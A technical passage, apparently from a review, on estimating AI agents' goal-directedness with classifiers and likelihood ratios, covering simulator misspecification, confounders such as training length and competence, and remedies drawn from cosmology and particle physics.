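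Starting both classes from the same model removes some errors. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues describe a similar approach in particle physics, where ATLAS measured the ratio of W to Z boson production because errors that affect both largely cancel. Likewise, a classifier can't distinguish the classes by anything both inherit unchanged from LLaMA-2-7B. But the likelihood ratio then compares two ways of fine-tuning that model, and a model trained in another way may fit neither.

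### Neural inference with the wrong simulator

Scientists have the same problem when their simulator omits something that happens in nature. *A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) gives the example of a coastal flood simulator based on past storms. For a rare storm of the highest category, a network trained on this simulator may confidently infer parameters that underestimate the surge. The review calls this a "silent failure" because nobody notices it without extra checks.

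Older methods usually fail more predictably than neural networks. When the model is wrong, Markov chain Monte Carlo, which explores parameter values using an explicit likelihood, converges on the parameters that bring the model closest to the true process in Kullback–Leibler divergence. *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (2026) describes this answer as wrong but interpretable. Neural networks have no such guarantee. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (2024) found that the two approaches gave nearly identical results when the simulator was correct but considerably different results when it was wrong. The network's results worsened gradually as the gap between simulator and reality grew.

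The usual explanation is a lack of training data. *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators* (2026) points out that the network has to extrapolate when an observation lies in the extreme tail of the simulated data. *Robust Neural Posterior Estimation and Statistical Model Criticism* (2022) notes that the network's approximation is often poor for observations the simulator would rarely produce. Dax and colleagues add that methods with an explicit likelihood are more robust only if the observation is improbable, rather than impossible, under the model.

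The problem is hard to avoid in model comparison, the task closest to estimating G. *Improving the Accuracy of Amortized Model Comparison with Self-Consistency* notes that anyone who compares models expects some of them to fit badly. The comparison therefore needs accurate results for badly fitting models, but neural methods can be "arbitrarily wrong" for these. *Extending Evidence Accumulation Models to Bounded Continuous Self-report Data* (2026) used a classifier to compare two psychological models and warns that the classifier's predictions become unstable if neither model generated the data. Averaging several networks and adding simulated contaminants to the training data gave more reliable results.

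### Networks trained on other galaxies

The CAMELS project, a collection of thousands of simulated universes grouped into suites, provides some of the clearest tests of this problem. The suites in these tests all simulate gravity, but use different approximations for processes too small to simulate directly, such as supernovae and the growth of black holes. Researchers can train a network on one suite and test it on another, so that the training simulator is wrong for the test data but the correct answers are known.

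*The CAMELS-CROCODILE Simulation Suite* (2026) reports such a test. An existing network had been trained on a suite called IllustrisTNG to infer the density of matter and σ₈, a measure of how clumpy the matter is, from the positions and velocities of galaxies. The researchers applied it without retraining to 201 simulations from a new suite. Its typical error rose from 0.035 to 0.132 for the matter density and from 0.093 to 0.124 for σ₈, which was no better than always guessing the average. In several simulated universes with a true density between about 0.35 and 0.5, it inferred values between 0.07 and 0.12.

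The network's uncertainty estimates hardly reflected these errors. The table shows the average squared error divided by the network's predicted variance, a ratio that should be about 1.

| Simulations in the new suite | Matter density | σ₈ |
|---|---|---|
| 27 with the default settings | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 155 with varied settings and no more galaxies than in the IllustrisTNG set | 4.6 | 22 |
| all 201 with varied settings | 30 | 25 |

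The last row leaves out the three worst simulations for each number. With them, the averages are 56 and 265.

A researcher who tested only the default settings would have concluded that the network was well calibrated, even in the new suite. The default universes contain about 6,000 galaxies each, well within the range of the training data. The worst failures came almost entirely from 46 universes with more galaxies than any in the IllustrisTNG set. The network receives the number of galaxies as an input and responds wrongly to changes in it. When a change in one numerical setting raised the number from 5,100 to 9,200 while matter density and σ₈ stayed the same, the inferred σ₈ rose from 0.74 to 0.89, an increase of about 2.5 times the stated uncertainty.

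Other tests were more successful. Baldwin, Genel and Villaescusa-Navarro (2026), in *Inductive Biases in Field-Level Cosmological Inference from Galaxy Catalogs*, trained networks on a suite called ASTRID, partly because its number of galaxies varies widely. Their graph networks estimated the matter density with an average error of about 10 per cent on ASTRID and 10 to 17 per cent on other suites. Always guessing the average gives an error of more than 40 per cent.

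Even so, the uncertainties were less reliable than the estimates. For one of their networks, which used only velocities, the true density should have fallen within one stated standard deviation of the estimate 68 per cent of the time. It did so 66 per cent of the time on ASTRID but only 49 per cent on a version of IllustrisTNG. It should have fallen within two standard deviations 95 per cent of the time, but did so 92 per cent of the time on ASTRID and 84 per cent on the same version of IllustrisTNG.

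Even small differences between simulators can cause errors. In *Field-Level Comparison and Robustness Analysis of Cosmological N-body Simulations* (2025), which used gravity-only codes, a network trained on one code, Gadget, was wrong by more than 20 per cent for both the matter density and σ₈ when tested on another, Ramses. These codes solve the same physical problem by different numerical methods, and they have far more in common with each other than a language model has with URS or UPS.

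### Checking whether either process fits

None of the calibration tests would detect these failures, because the fresh policies they use all come from URS and UPS. Dax and colleagues list this reliance on simulated data among the main limits of calibration tests. This limit is in addition to the overconfidence that Delaunoy and others found even when the simulator was correct.

Evaluators can instead check how well each process fits on its own. *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a practical guide, recommends a prior predictive check, which compares the real observation with a range of simulated ones before any inference. Suppose a policy in the ten-state world stays put in all ten states. Far-sighted optimisation would not produce this policy, so a two-way classifier should assign it to UPS with near certainty. But only about one UPS policy in a million stays put in every state. A simple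 rule such as "never move" explains the policy much better than either process does.

The check requires a suitable statistic, such as the number of self-loops. The probability of the policy itself is not suitable, because every deterministic policy in this world has a probability of about one in a million under UPS. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues similarly point out that a rare event is not evidence against a model that predicts such events at the observed rate. The evaluator should choose the statistic in advance, since any policy will look unusual in some respect.

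With many observations, scientists can train a classifier to separate real data from simulated data and so find the differences between them. Someone evaluating one deployed model has only one policy. They can observe many of its actions, but these don't show how often the process that made the model would produce other policies.

An evaluator can also detect unfamiliar inputs automatically. A network reduces each input to a few summary statistics, and the evaluator flags a new input if its statistics are unusually far from those of the training inputs. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* uses this method, but reports that a network with the minimum number of summary statistics missed some kinds of misspecification. In the comparison of gravity codes, the results of a check for unfamiliar inputs agreed with the failures of inference.

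The method can't detect differences that the summaries leave out. If the only summary is the number of self-loops, policies from the process that avoids self-loops look like ordinary optimal policies. Similarly, in the galaxy tests, an alarm based on the number of galaxies would have flagged the 46 most extreme universes, but the network was still badly overconfident about σ₈ in the other 155.

Also, an alarm gives the evaluator a reason to distrust the ratio but doesn't provide a better one. If the training set consists of random tables and solutions to random rewards, a good detector should raise an alarm for every capable language model.

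### Widening the training set

An evaluator who suspects a particular third process can add it as another class. Suppose a classifier's only input is whether a policy has at most one self-loop, and its three equally common classes are URS, UPS and a process that avoids self-loops. For a policy with at most one self-loop, adding the third class lowers the probability of URS from 80 to 45 per cent. The process that avoids self-loops also gets 45 per cent, and UPS gets 11 per cent.

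The likelihood ratio of URS against UPS is still 4.1, but the evaluator can now see that a process without goals explains the feature equally well. To separate URS from that process, the evaluator needs more information, such as whether the policy ignores a better route. Even with complete information about the policy, the evaluator can't distinguish a planner from a table that stores all of the planner's answers. Any list of classes may also omit the process that made the system under test.

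Evaluators can also vary how they generate each class, so that the classifier has to rely on features that stay the same. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues compare this to robotics, where engineers randomise a simulator's settings so that the robot copes better with the real world. Baldwin and colleagues made ten catalogues from each simulated universe, each with a different minimum galaxy mass, because earlier networks trained with a single cut-off had failed on other suites. *The CAMELS-CROCODILE Simulation Suite* recounts that de Santi and colleagues found in 2023 that only their ASTRID-trained network worked well across suites, and attributed this mainly to the wide range of galaxy numbers in its training data.

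The evaluator could vary the solver, the length of training and the accuracy of the agent's beliefs about the world. But a wider range of agents changes the hypothesis that G tests, and it protects the evaluator only against differences within that range. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) warns that a network can be insensitive to the choice between two physics simulators and still be wrong about nature, because nature may behave like neither.

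### Correcting the ratio with real cases

The most direct remedy would be to correct the classifier using real systems with known labels. Physicists do this when they use calibration measurements to adjust a simulated detector. They can also reweight simulated events to match real ones, though reweighting can't create kinds of events that the simulator never produces.

Such corrections assume that the quantity of interest means the same thing in the simulator and in reality. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (2025) makes this assumption explicit. Reality may distort the data in ways the simulator omits, but the parameters must keep their meaning. The density of matter meets this condition, since it is a property of both simulated universes and the real one. "Drawn from URS" doesn't meet it, because a language model wasn't drawn from URS or UPS and so has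 no correct label for a classifier to recover.

People could label systems by how goal-directed they seem, but they would first have to agree on a definition. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that ground truth is hard to establish because definitions vary, and judge their classifiers by their loss and by how well they generalise across datasets. Predictive checks, alarms for unfamiliar inputs and additional classes can be used without labelled real systems, but nobody can then measure how often these defences leave an evaluator with a misleading score. *A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference* reports that no method fully solves the problem of a simulator with the wrong structure, even in the sciences.

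In small worlds, evaluators can at least run a test like those in the CAMELS project. They can leave imitators, reactive rules and partly trained optimisers out of the training set, calculate the exact G of these policies, and compare it with the classifier's estimates. This would show how well the classifier extrapolates to policies unlike its training examples, but not whether URS or UPS explains those policies well.

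## Confounders: what else separates the two sets of policies

A likelihood ratio between two processes is evidence about goals only if the processes differ in nothing but goals. They usually also differ in other ways, such as training length or learning algorithm. A classifier uses any difference that lowers its loss, so even an accurate ratio may mostly reflect one of these confounders.

Suppose a classifier's only input is whether a policy rarely leaves the agent where it is. Long training makes this feature more common, even in policies without a goal:

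| Training | Goal-directed policies with the feature | Goalless policies with the feature | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| long | 40% | 10% | 4 |
| short | 10% | 5% | 2 |

If all the goal-directed examples had long training and all the goalless ones had short training, the ratio for the feature would be 40/5 = 8. This is a product of two ratios:

40/5 = (40/10) × (10/5)

Only the first factor is evidence about goals, because it compares goal-directed with goalless policies after equally long training. The second compares long with short training among goalless policies. A confounder can also hide evidence. If the training lengths were swapped, the ratio would be 10/10 = 1. The usual calibration tests detect neither error, because new policies from the same two processes have the same confounder.

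In experiments on policies, the main candidates are:

- the amount of training, since a policy with little training still contains actions left over from its starting point
- the learning algorithm, which may leave recognisable habits
- the size of the values that a learning algorithm stores
- self-loops, which optimised policies tend to avoid but which a process without goals can avoid too
- competence, since an agent may pursue a goal badly.

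### The taxi experiments

Xu and Rivera ran into several of these in their taxi game. They approximated USS and URS with Q-learning, an algorithm that stores an estimated value for each of the game's 3,000 combinations of state and action. After each step, it adjusts one estimate:

new value = old value + 0.01 × (reward + 0.99 × best value in the next state − old value)

Xu and Rivera trained 50 tables of values on rewards from USS and 50 on rewards from URS, for 10,000 episodes each. Each finished policy takes the action with the highest value in its table for the current state.

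The stored values were much smaller under USS, partly because USS puts rewards on only five of the 500 states. The best of five rewards drawn between −1 and 1 averages 0.67, while the best of 500 is almost 1. But multiplying every stored value by ten doesn't change the policy, so the size of the values isn't evidence about behaviour. Xu and Rivera therefore gave the classifiers only the actions.

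They also worried that the classifiers might measure how much training a policy had received. As a control, they added policies from Monte Carlo tree search to half of the USS and URS data. This algorithm simulates many possible continuations before choosing an action.

They trained 40 graph networks at a time and kept those with a test loss below 0.6. Always answering 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69. At a loss of 0.6, the typical probability given to the correct class is only 0.55, so the cut-off removed only networks that had learned next to nothing. The remaining networks then rated three new sets of policies:

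- standard policies, trained with Q-learning on the game's own rewards (20 for delivering the passenger, −10 for an illegal pick-up or drop-off, and −1 for any other step)
- tree-search policies, which used the standard tables to guide 1,000 simulations
- altered policies, in which each action that left the taxi in place had a 50 per cent chance of being swapped for one that moved it.

The networks rated the standard policies as strongly URS, which indicates goal-directedness in the comparison with UPS and dense rewards in the comparison with USS. Tree-search policies got similar but less extreme ratings, although Xu and Rivera had expected them to look more goal-directed. In another ensemble, with an average loss of about 0.5, the networks that compared URS with UPS rated the tree-search policies as less goal-directed than the standard ones.

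The networks classified the altered policies as URS even more strongly than the standard ones. This was surprising because, when rewards depend on states, a good policy should stay in the best state it can reach, so removing the actions that keep it there should make it look less optimised.

Xu and Rivera suggest that the standard game differs from their sparse rewards because it rewards a delivery only once, while an agent can collect a randomly placed reward repeatedly. They describe this explanation as incomplete and the experiments as inconclusive. The ratings also depended on how they defined sparsity. When USS put rewards on 10 per cent of states instead of 1 per cent, all the test policies moved considerably closer to USS.

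The comparison with UPS has a further problem. To avoid numerical trouble, Xu and Rivera trained the standard policies in this test for only ten episodes. An episode of the standard game lasts at most 200 steps, so ten episodes update at most 2,000 of the 3,000 stored values. This is far too little training to learn the game, yet the networks rated the policies as strongly URS. The rating can't have depended on how well the policies achieved the game's goal.

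One possible cause is the set of states in which the taxi never acts. The game has 25 taxi positions, five passenger locations and four destinations, which makes 500 states. In 100 of them, the passenger is already at the destination and the game is over, so Q-learning never updates the values there. If the Q-table starts at zero and the program breaks ties by taking the first action, every trained policy has the same action in all 100 states.

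UPS picks those actions at random. A UPS policy contains the first action about 83 times, while a trained policy would contain it about 167 times if it used all six actions equally in the other 400 states. The gap is ten standard deviations, so a network could separate URS from UPS by counting actions. Comparing USS with URS avoids this problem because both use the same learning algorithm.

Another possible cause is how often the taxi stays put. UPS assigns a pick-up or drop-off to a third of all states, and this nearly always leaves the taxi where it is. If the networks had learned to treat frequent staying as a sign of UPS, they would have rated the altered policies as even less like UPS than the standard ones, which is what happened.

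### Scrambled policies

Xu and Rivera also tested the networks against a different definition of coherence, proposed by John Wentworth. He considers a policy coherent over the long term if it fits some assignment of values to states, with no rewards along the way. In the two-state world, "go to A and stay" passes this test if A is worth more than B. "Always move" and "always stay" both fail unless the two states are worth the same. If rewards depend only on states, as in the taxi experiments, G agrees with this test in the two-state world, where it is 2 for the policies that pass and 0 for the others.

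To make incoherent policies, Xu and Rivera changed 70 to 80 actions in each standard policy so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The ratings stayed about the same. Xu and Rivera then swapped every even-numbered action with the odd-numbered one after it, which exchanges north with south, east with west, and pick-up with drop-off. After the swap, the taxi drives in the opposite direction at every step, but a policy that stayed in place by attempting a useless pick-up still stays there. The ratings again did not change. They call this strong evidence that the networks measured something other than Wentworth's coherence, such as how often a policy stays in a state.

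A blog post from April 2024 describes an earlier version of these experiments with more encouraging results:

| | April 2024 post | Xu and Rivera |
|---|---|---|
| sparse class | rewards only on final states | rewards on 1% of states |
| training of the example policies | 1,000 episodes | 10,000 episodes |
| standard policies | resembled the sparse class, but less so after about 10,000 episodes | resembled URS, whatever the length of training |
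| scrambled policies | lower ratings | about the same ratings |
| conclusion | ratings match intuition | inconclusive |

Several things changed between the two versions, so nobody can tell which one reversed the results. But a property of the taxi policies themselves should not depend so much on these changes.

The falling ratings in the post suggest that the amount of training is a confounder. The classifier was trained on policies with 1,000 episodes of training and became unreliable for policies with more than ten times as many. The post concludes, worryingly, that evaluators may need to use about as much computation on each example as developers used on the model under test.

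In the later paper, the ratings for USS against URS stayed close to zero for any training length beyond about ten episodes. Xu and Rivera take this as a sign that briefly trained examples are enough. But ratings this close to the bottom of their scale would look just as stable if the networks' outputs no longer depended on the policies.

The scrambling test has a weakness too. Scrambled policies should score lower against UPS, because optimisation would rarely produce them. But when USS is compared with URS, both processes are very unlikely to produce a scrambled policy, and either could be the more likely source. If scrambling leaves the scores unchanged, they don't track coherence, but the estimated ratio may still be right.

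Xu and Rivera also asked whether Wentworth's definition suits trained agents. During training, they measured the gap between each stored value and 0.99 times the best value in the next state. The gap should shrink to zero if there are no rewards along the way, but it grew. Successful Q-learning should produce this growth in this game, because each stored value approaches the immediate reward plus 0.99 times the next state's best value. The gap then approaches the size of the immediate reward, which is 1 for a move and 10 for an illegal pick-up or drop-off, or about 4 on average. Xu and Rivera think the comparison is probably unfair, and it doesn't count against either definition.

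### Fine-tuned language models

Xu and Rivera's experiments with LLaMA-2-7B raise the same question about the amount of training. They fine-tuned the one-token and all-token versions on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and trained the classifier on the activations. They then tested it on versions fine-tuned on Orca-Math, another set of mathematics problems.

The classifier identified the all-token loss with an accuracy above 70 per cent. Its accuracy rose with further fine-tuning of the models, and repeating the experiment with another random seed made almost no difference. Models with a loss on ten tokens fell between the two extremes. The classifier therefore learned something that carries over to a different set of problems.

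Xu and Rivera also tried a model trained with direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the preferred answer in each pair relative to the other. The classifier labelled the model sparse about 66 per cent of the time. They consider this label correct because the method gives only one training signal per text, but they call the result tentative. The label is debatable, since that one signal changes the probabilities of all the tokens in both answers.

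A rival explanation is that the classifier detects how much training signal a model received. The design of the losses makes this plausible. The all-token loss is the average of the losses on the individual tokens. If a text has three tokens with losses of 1, 2 and 6, the all-token loss is 3. The loss on one randomly chosen token is 1, 2 or 6 with equal probability, so it also averages 3. Both models therefore have the same objective on average, but the one-token model gets a much noisier estimate of it. For a text of 200 tokens whose contributions are independent, the variance is 200 times as large.

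In USS, by contrast, the rewards stay where they are throughout training, so most transitions never earn any. With a new random token each time, every part of the text counts sooner or later. (One passage in the paper's appendix describes the code as taking the last tokens instead of random ones. In that case the objectives would differ, but so would the position of the trained tokens.)

None of the reported results separates the two explanations. One token, ten tokens and all tokens are in the same order whether one ranks them by sparsity or by amount of signal, and preference training can count as low on both. A classifier of either kind would also improve as the models moved further from their common starting point. Other tests would give different results:

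| Model | Rating if the classifier detects sparsity | Rating if it detects the amount of signal |
|---|---|---|
| all-token loss, stopped very early | dense | sparse |
| one-token loss, 200 texts per update | sparse | dense |

The decisive control would give both kinds of model the same number of scored tokens, per update and in total. With 200-token texts, each update would use 200 texts for the one-token model and one text for the all-token model. The one-token model would then see a greater variety of texts, which is a new difference. The early-stopped model helps here because it has seen few texts but was trained with the all-token loss. If the ratings follow the number of scored tokens in both tests, the classifier is detecting the amount of training signal.

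A loss closer to USS would only ever score one kind of token, such as the digits of the final answer. Each class would also need many separately trained models. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that their classifiers may have learned quirks of the fine-tuning process, and recommend adding models trained with other settings and on more datasets.

### Competence

Competence is harder to separate from goal-directedness, because an agent that pursues a goal badly can behave like one without a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard give the extreme example of a stone that craves cheese. It can't move, so its behaviour is the same whatever it wants.

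The two-state world shows how quickly incompetence destroys the evidence. Let rewards depend on states, and suppose that in each state the agent independently settles on the wrong action with some probability. The last column is the average log ratio for policies from such agents, calculated with the correct error rate:

| Probability of a wrong action | G for "go and stay" policies | G for "always move" and "always stay" | Average evidence (nats) |
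|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 1.64 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| 30% | 1.16 | 0.84 | 0.013 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |

All these agents have a goal, but those with an error rate of 30 per cent provide only about a fiftieth as much evidence as perfect ones. An evaluator who assumes agents are perfect makes a worse mistake, because a single wrong action turns "go to A and stay" into "always move" or "always stay", and the evaluator would score either of those at 0.

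*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* deals with competence by comparing an agent with what its own abilities would allow:

score = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

One of the tasks is to build the tallest tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements of their heights. The heights are uniformly distributed between 5 and 10 cm. With three blocks to choose from, random towers average 15 cm and the best possible towers average 16.25 cm. Suppose a model measures well enough to average 16.2 cm, but its towers average only 15.9 cm. Its score is (15.9 − 15)/(16.2 − 15) = 0.75. A less capable model that could average at most 15.9 cm would score 1 for the same towers. For the stone, the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined. This is reasonable, because we can't learn anything from watching the stone.

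To find out how well a model could do with the abilities it has, the study tested each ability separately. It had the model estimate the height of one block, recorded the errors, and then simulated 10,000 towers built with errors of that size. The study covered eight models from 2024 and early 2025 on four tasks, with 30 runs for each number of blocks.

Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. The researchers found that longer prompts did not explain the drop in performance. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified tower, but when they also had to plan it, they did no better than the other models and so got lower scores. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also made mistakes in that task, but scored very high because they did about as well as their separate abilities allowed.

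The measure relies on models trying harder on small tasks than on large ones. A model that made equally little effort on both would seem fully goal-directed. The measure also covers only the goal stated in the prompt. If training has taught a model to keep its answers short, it may skip measurements to pursue that other goal, and its score will fall.

Arghal and colleagues also treat competence as a confounder, but look for it inside the model. In their mazes, GPT-OSS-20B chose an optimal step 97.3 per cent of the time on 7 by 7 grids and 78.7 per cent on 15 by 15 grids. It was always right in mazes without inner walls, and right 66.6 per cent of the time in the densest ones. This drop in accuracy is not evidence that the model wants to reach the goal less when there are more walls.

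To test whether the model's mistakes came from inaccurate beliefs about the maze, the researchers trained classifiers to reconstruct the grid from its activations. The classifiers got about 70 per cent of the squares right. On average, 82.5 per cent of the model's steps were optimal on the reconstructed map. Of the steps that were suboptimal in the real maze, 57.9 per cent were optimal on that map, so many mistakes may reflect wrong beliefs rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

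Chance could account for part of this figure. In an open grid, two of the four steps usually bring the agent closer to the goal, so even an unrelated map would justify about half of all mistakes. In a dense maze, usually only one step does, so such a map would justify about a quarter. The reconstructed maps justified 88.4 per cent of mistakes in sparsely walled grids and 37.4 per cent in the densest ones. Both figures are above chance, but the second is not far above it. The model's steps also fit the real maze better than the reconstructed maps, so the maps can't be an exact record of its beliefs.

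Agents in the two classes also need to be similarly competent. If USS agents rarely find their few rewards during training, they will be less competent than URS agents after the same number of episodes. A classifier could then separate the two by their mistakes.

### How physicists handle nuisance parameters

Physicists face this problem whenever an uncertain property of a detector changes the data. They call such a property a nuisance parameter and have several ways to handle it. *Uncertainty Aware Learning for High Energy Physics* (Ghosh, Nachman and Whiteson, 2021) compares the main ones on an artificial problem and on simulated Higgs bosons.

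In the artificial problem, signal events scatter around a point on a circle, and background events scatter around the opposite point. The nuisance parameter is the angle of the line between the two points, which ranges from 0 to 90 degrees. An ordinary classifier trained at 45 degrees scores a random signal event above a random background event 97.8 per cent of the time when the true angle is 45 degrees, and 92.4 per cent of the time when it is 90 degrees.

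**Varying the parameter.** The simplest remedy is to simulate data with many values of the nuisance parameter and leave its value out of the classifier's input. *Scalable inference with Autoregressive Neural Ratio Estimation* (Anau Montel, Alvey and Weniger, 2023) explains that the classifier then learns a ratio averaged over all the values. An analyst can include many nuisance parameters this way, but the paper cautions that the data become mostly noise if every parameter adds its own variation.

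The averaged classifier fits no particular value very well. In the artificial problem, its measurements were somewhat less precise than the ordinary classifier's at 45 degrees, and at 90 degrees it too was much worse than the best method.

For policies, the evaluator would draw training length at random from the same distribution for both classes. If half the policies in the first table of this section had long training and half had short, the ratio for the feature would be (40 + 10)/(10 + 5), or about 3.3. This method removes the false ratio of 8, but the new ratio is slightly too low for policies with long training and too high for those with short training.

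Ghosh and colleagues recommend adding the nuisance parameter to the classifier's inputs. In the artificial problem, a classifier trained this way still scored 97.8 per cent at both angles. In the Higgs problem, where the nuisance parameter was the energy scale of tau particles, such a classifier performed as well as classifiers trained specifically for the parameter's true value.

The true value is unknown for real data, so Cranmer and colleagues propose evaluating the classifier at every candidate value. They tested this on 500 artificial observations with two unknown parameters, whose true values were 1 and −1. A single network with both parameters as inputs led to estimates of 1.008 and −1.004, compared with 1.012 and −0.922 from the exact likelihood. The drawback is that the network has to learn a whole family of ratios, and Cranmer and colleagues say it is unclear how well it will perform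 on combinations of values absent from the training data.

This method suits policies well because developers know how long they trained a model and which algorithm they used. In the example, the classifier would return 4 for a policy trained for a long time and 2 for one trained briefly.

**Profiling.** If the value is unknown, physicists usually profile it, choosing the best fit separately for each hypothesis:

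profiled ratio = highest likelihood under hypothesis 1 / highest likelihood under hypothesis 0

This works if the data contain enough information about the nuisance parameter. In the artificial problem with a true angle of 90 degrees, a fit with the ordinary classifier couldn't distinguish 90 degrees from 0, but a fit with the angle-aware classifier could rule out small angles. With profiling, the remaining uncertainty about the angle makes the measurement of the signal less precise.

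Many collisions share the same detector settings, but an evaluator may learn little about a policy's training from that policy alone. In the example, the highest probabilities are 40 per cent for goal-directed policies and 10 per cent for goalless ones. The profiled ratio is therefore 4, even for a policy with short training, whose correct ratio is 2. An outside evaluator without access to training records would do better to report both ratios.

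**Adversarial training.** The last method tries to remove the parameter's influence altogether. A second network, the adversary, tries to work out the nuisance parameter from the classifier's output. Training then minimises

classifier's loss − λ × adversary's loss

so the classifier does best if its output helps with the main task but is useless to the adversary. The number λ determines how much accuracy training gives up for this.

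Ghosh and colleagues point out that in their artificial problem, a classifier completely unaffected by the angle could not separate signal from background at all. They had to settle for partial independence from the angle, and found no setting that worked well at both 45 and 90 degrees. The 2020 review *Dealing with Nuisance Parameters using Machine Learning in High Energy Physics* describes another comparison, in which adversarial training did slightly better than varying the parameter, though the question needed more work.

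The same thing would happen with the feature in the example. It is more common after long training in both classes, so a classifier with no other input can remove information about the length of training only by ignoring the feature, which makes the ratio always 1. This is a serious problem for policies because training is usually what makes them goal-directed, so removing every trace of training may also remove the traces of a goal.

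Ghosh and colleagues add that making a classifier's output independent of an uncertain factor can hide the uncertainty without reducing it. If the output doesn't depend on which of two simulators was used, it may still be wrong when both simulators are. Similarly, a classifier whose output is the same for Q-learning and tree search may still respond to patterns specific to a third algorithm.

### Matched designs

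Evaluators can often remove a confounder before training the classifier by making the two classes alike in everything except goals. Arghal and colleagues did something similar with mazes. They reflected, rotated or transposed each maze, or swapped its start and goal, which left its difficulty unchanged. None of these changes significantly affected the model's performance, so its results did not depend on the direction it had to travel.

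They also used a matched control for distractions. They placed a useless key on one of two equally short routes through a maze. The model picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs, although an agent indifferent between the routes would do so about half the time. It reached the goal in 71.4 per cent of runs with the key and 75.5 per cent of runs in identical mazes without it.

UPS is the hardest process to match because it involves no training. A substitute could run the learning program used for URS for the same number of episodes, but draw new rewards before each one. The agent would then have no lasting goal to learn, while the starting values, the tie-breaking rule and the states in which it never acts would be the same as for URS. The resulting policies would not be uniformly distributed, so G would compare URS with a new process instead of UPS. But a high ratio would be better evidence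 of a goal, because a classifier could no longer tell the two sets apart by detecting which policies came from the learning program.

Matching the length of training is easy but may not be enough. The April 2024 post used equal numbers of episodes for both classes, but suggests that matching how close each policy comes to the best possible reward might have been better. With sparse rewards, an agent may need more episodes to reach the same level, so an evaluator can't always match both. The evaluator can instead vary the number of episodes widely within each class, record both quantities for every policy, and check whether the classifier still separates the classes among policies that are similar in both.

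Each learning algorithm should produce half of its policies for one class and half for the other. Adding tree-search policies to both USS and URS was a step in this direction. A stricter test would leave one algorithm's policies out of the training data and measure the classifier's loss on them.

Self-loops need different treatment, since avoiding them is partly a result of optimisation. An evaluator could compare policies with equal numbers of self-loops. If the classifier then does no better than chance, it was probably relying only on self-loops. If it still beats chance, it must be using some other feature, such as whether the policy takes the better of two routes.

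An evaluator can check for any confounder directly by training a second classifier to separate policies that come from the same process but differ in that confounder, such as URS policies with long and short training. If the second classifier fails, the confounder probably leaves few traces in the policies. If it succeeds, the evaluator should compare the main classifier's ratings for the two groups. A large difference means that the ratings partly reflect training length, although some of it may be a real difference in agency, because longer training can also make policies better at pursuing their goals.

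Covering every combination of several confounders takes many policies. Two classes, two algorithms and three lengths of training make 12 combinations, so Xu and Rivera's 100 taxi policies would provide only about eight for each. But their taxi experiments took about three hours on a laptop. If the time grows in proportion to the number of policies, 100 for each combination would take about a day and a half.
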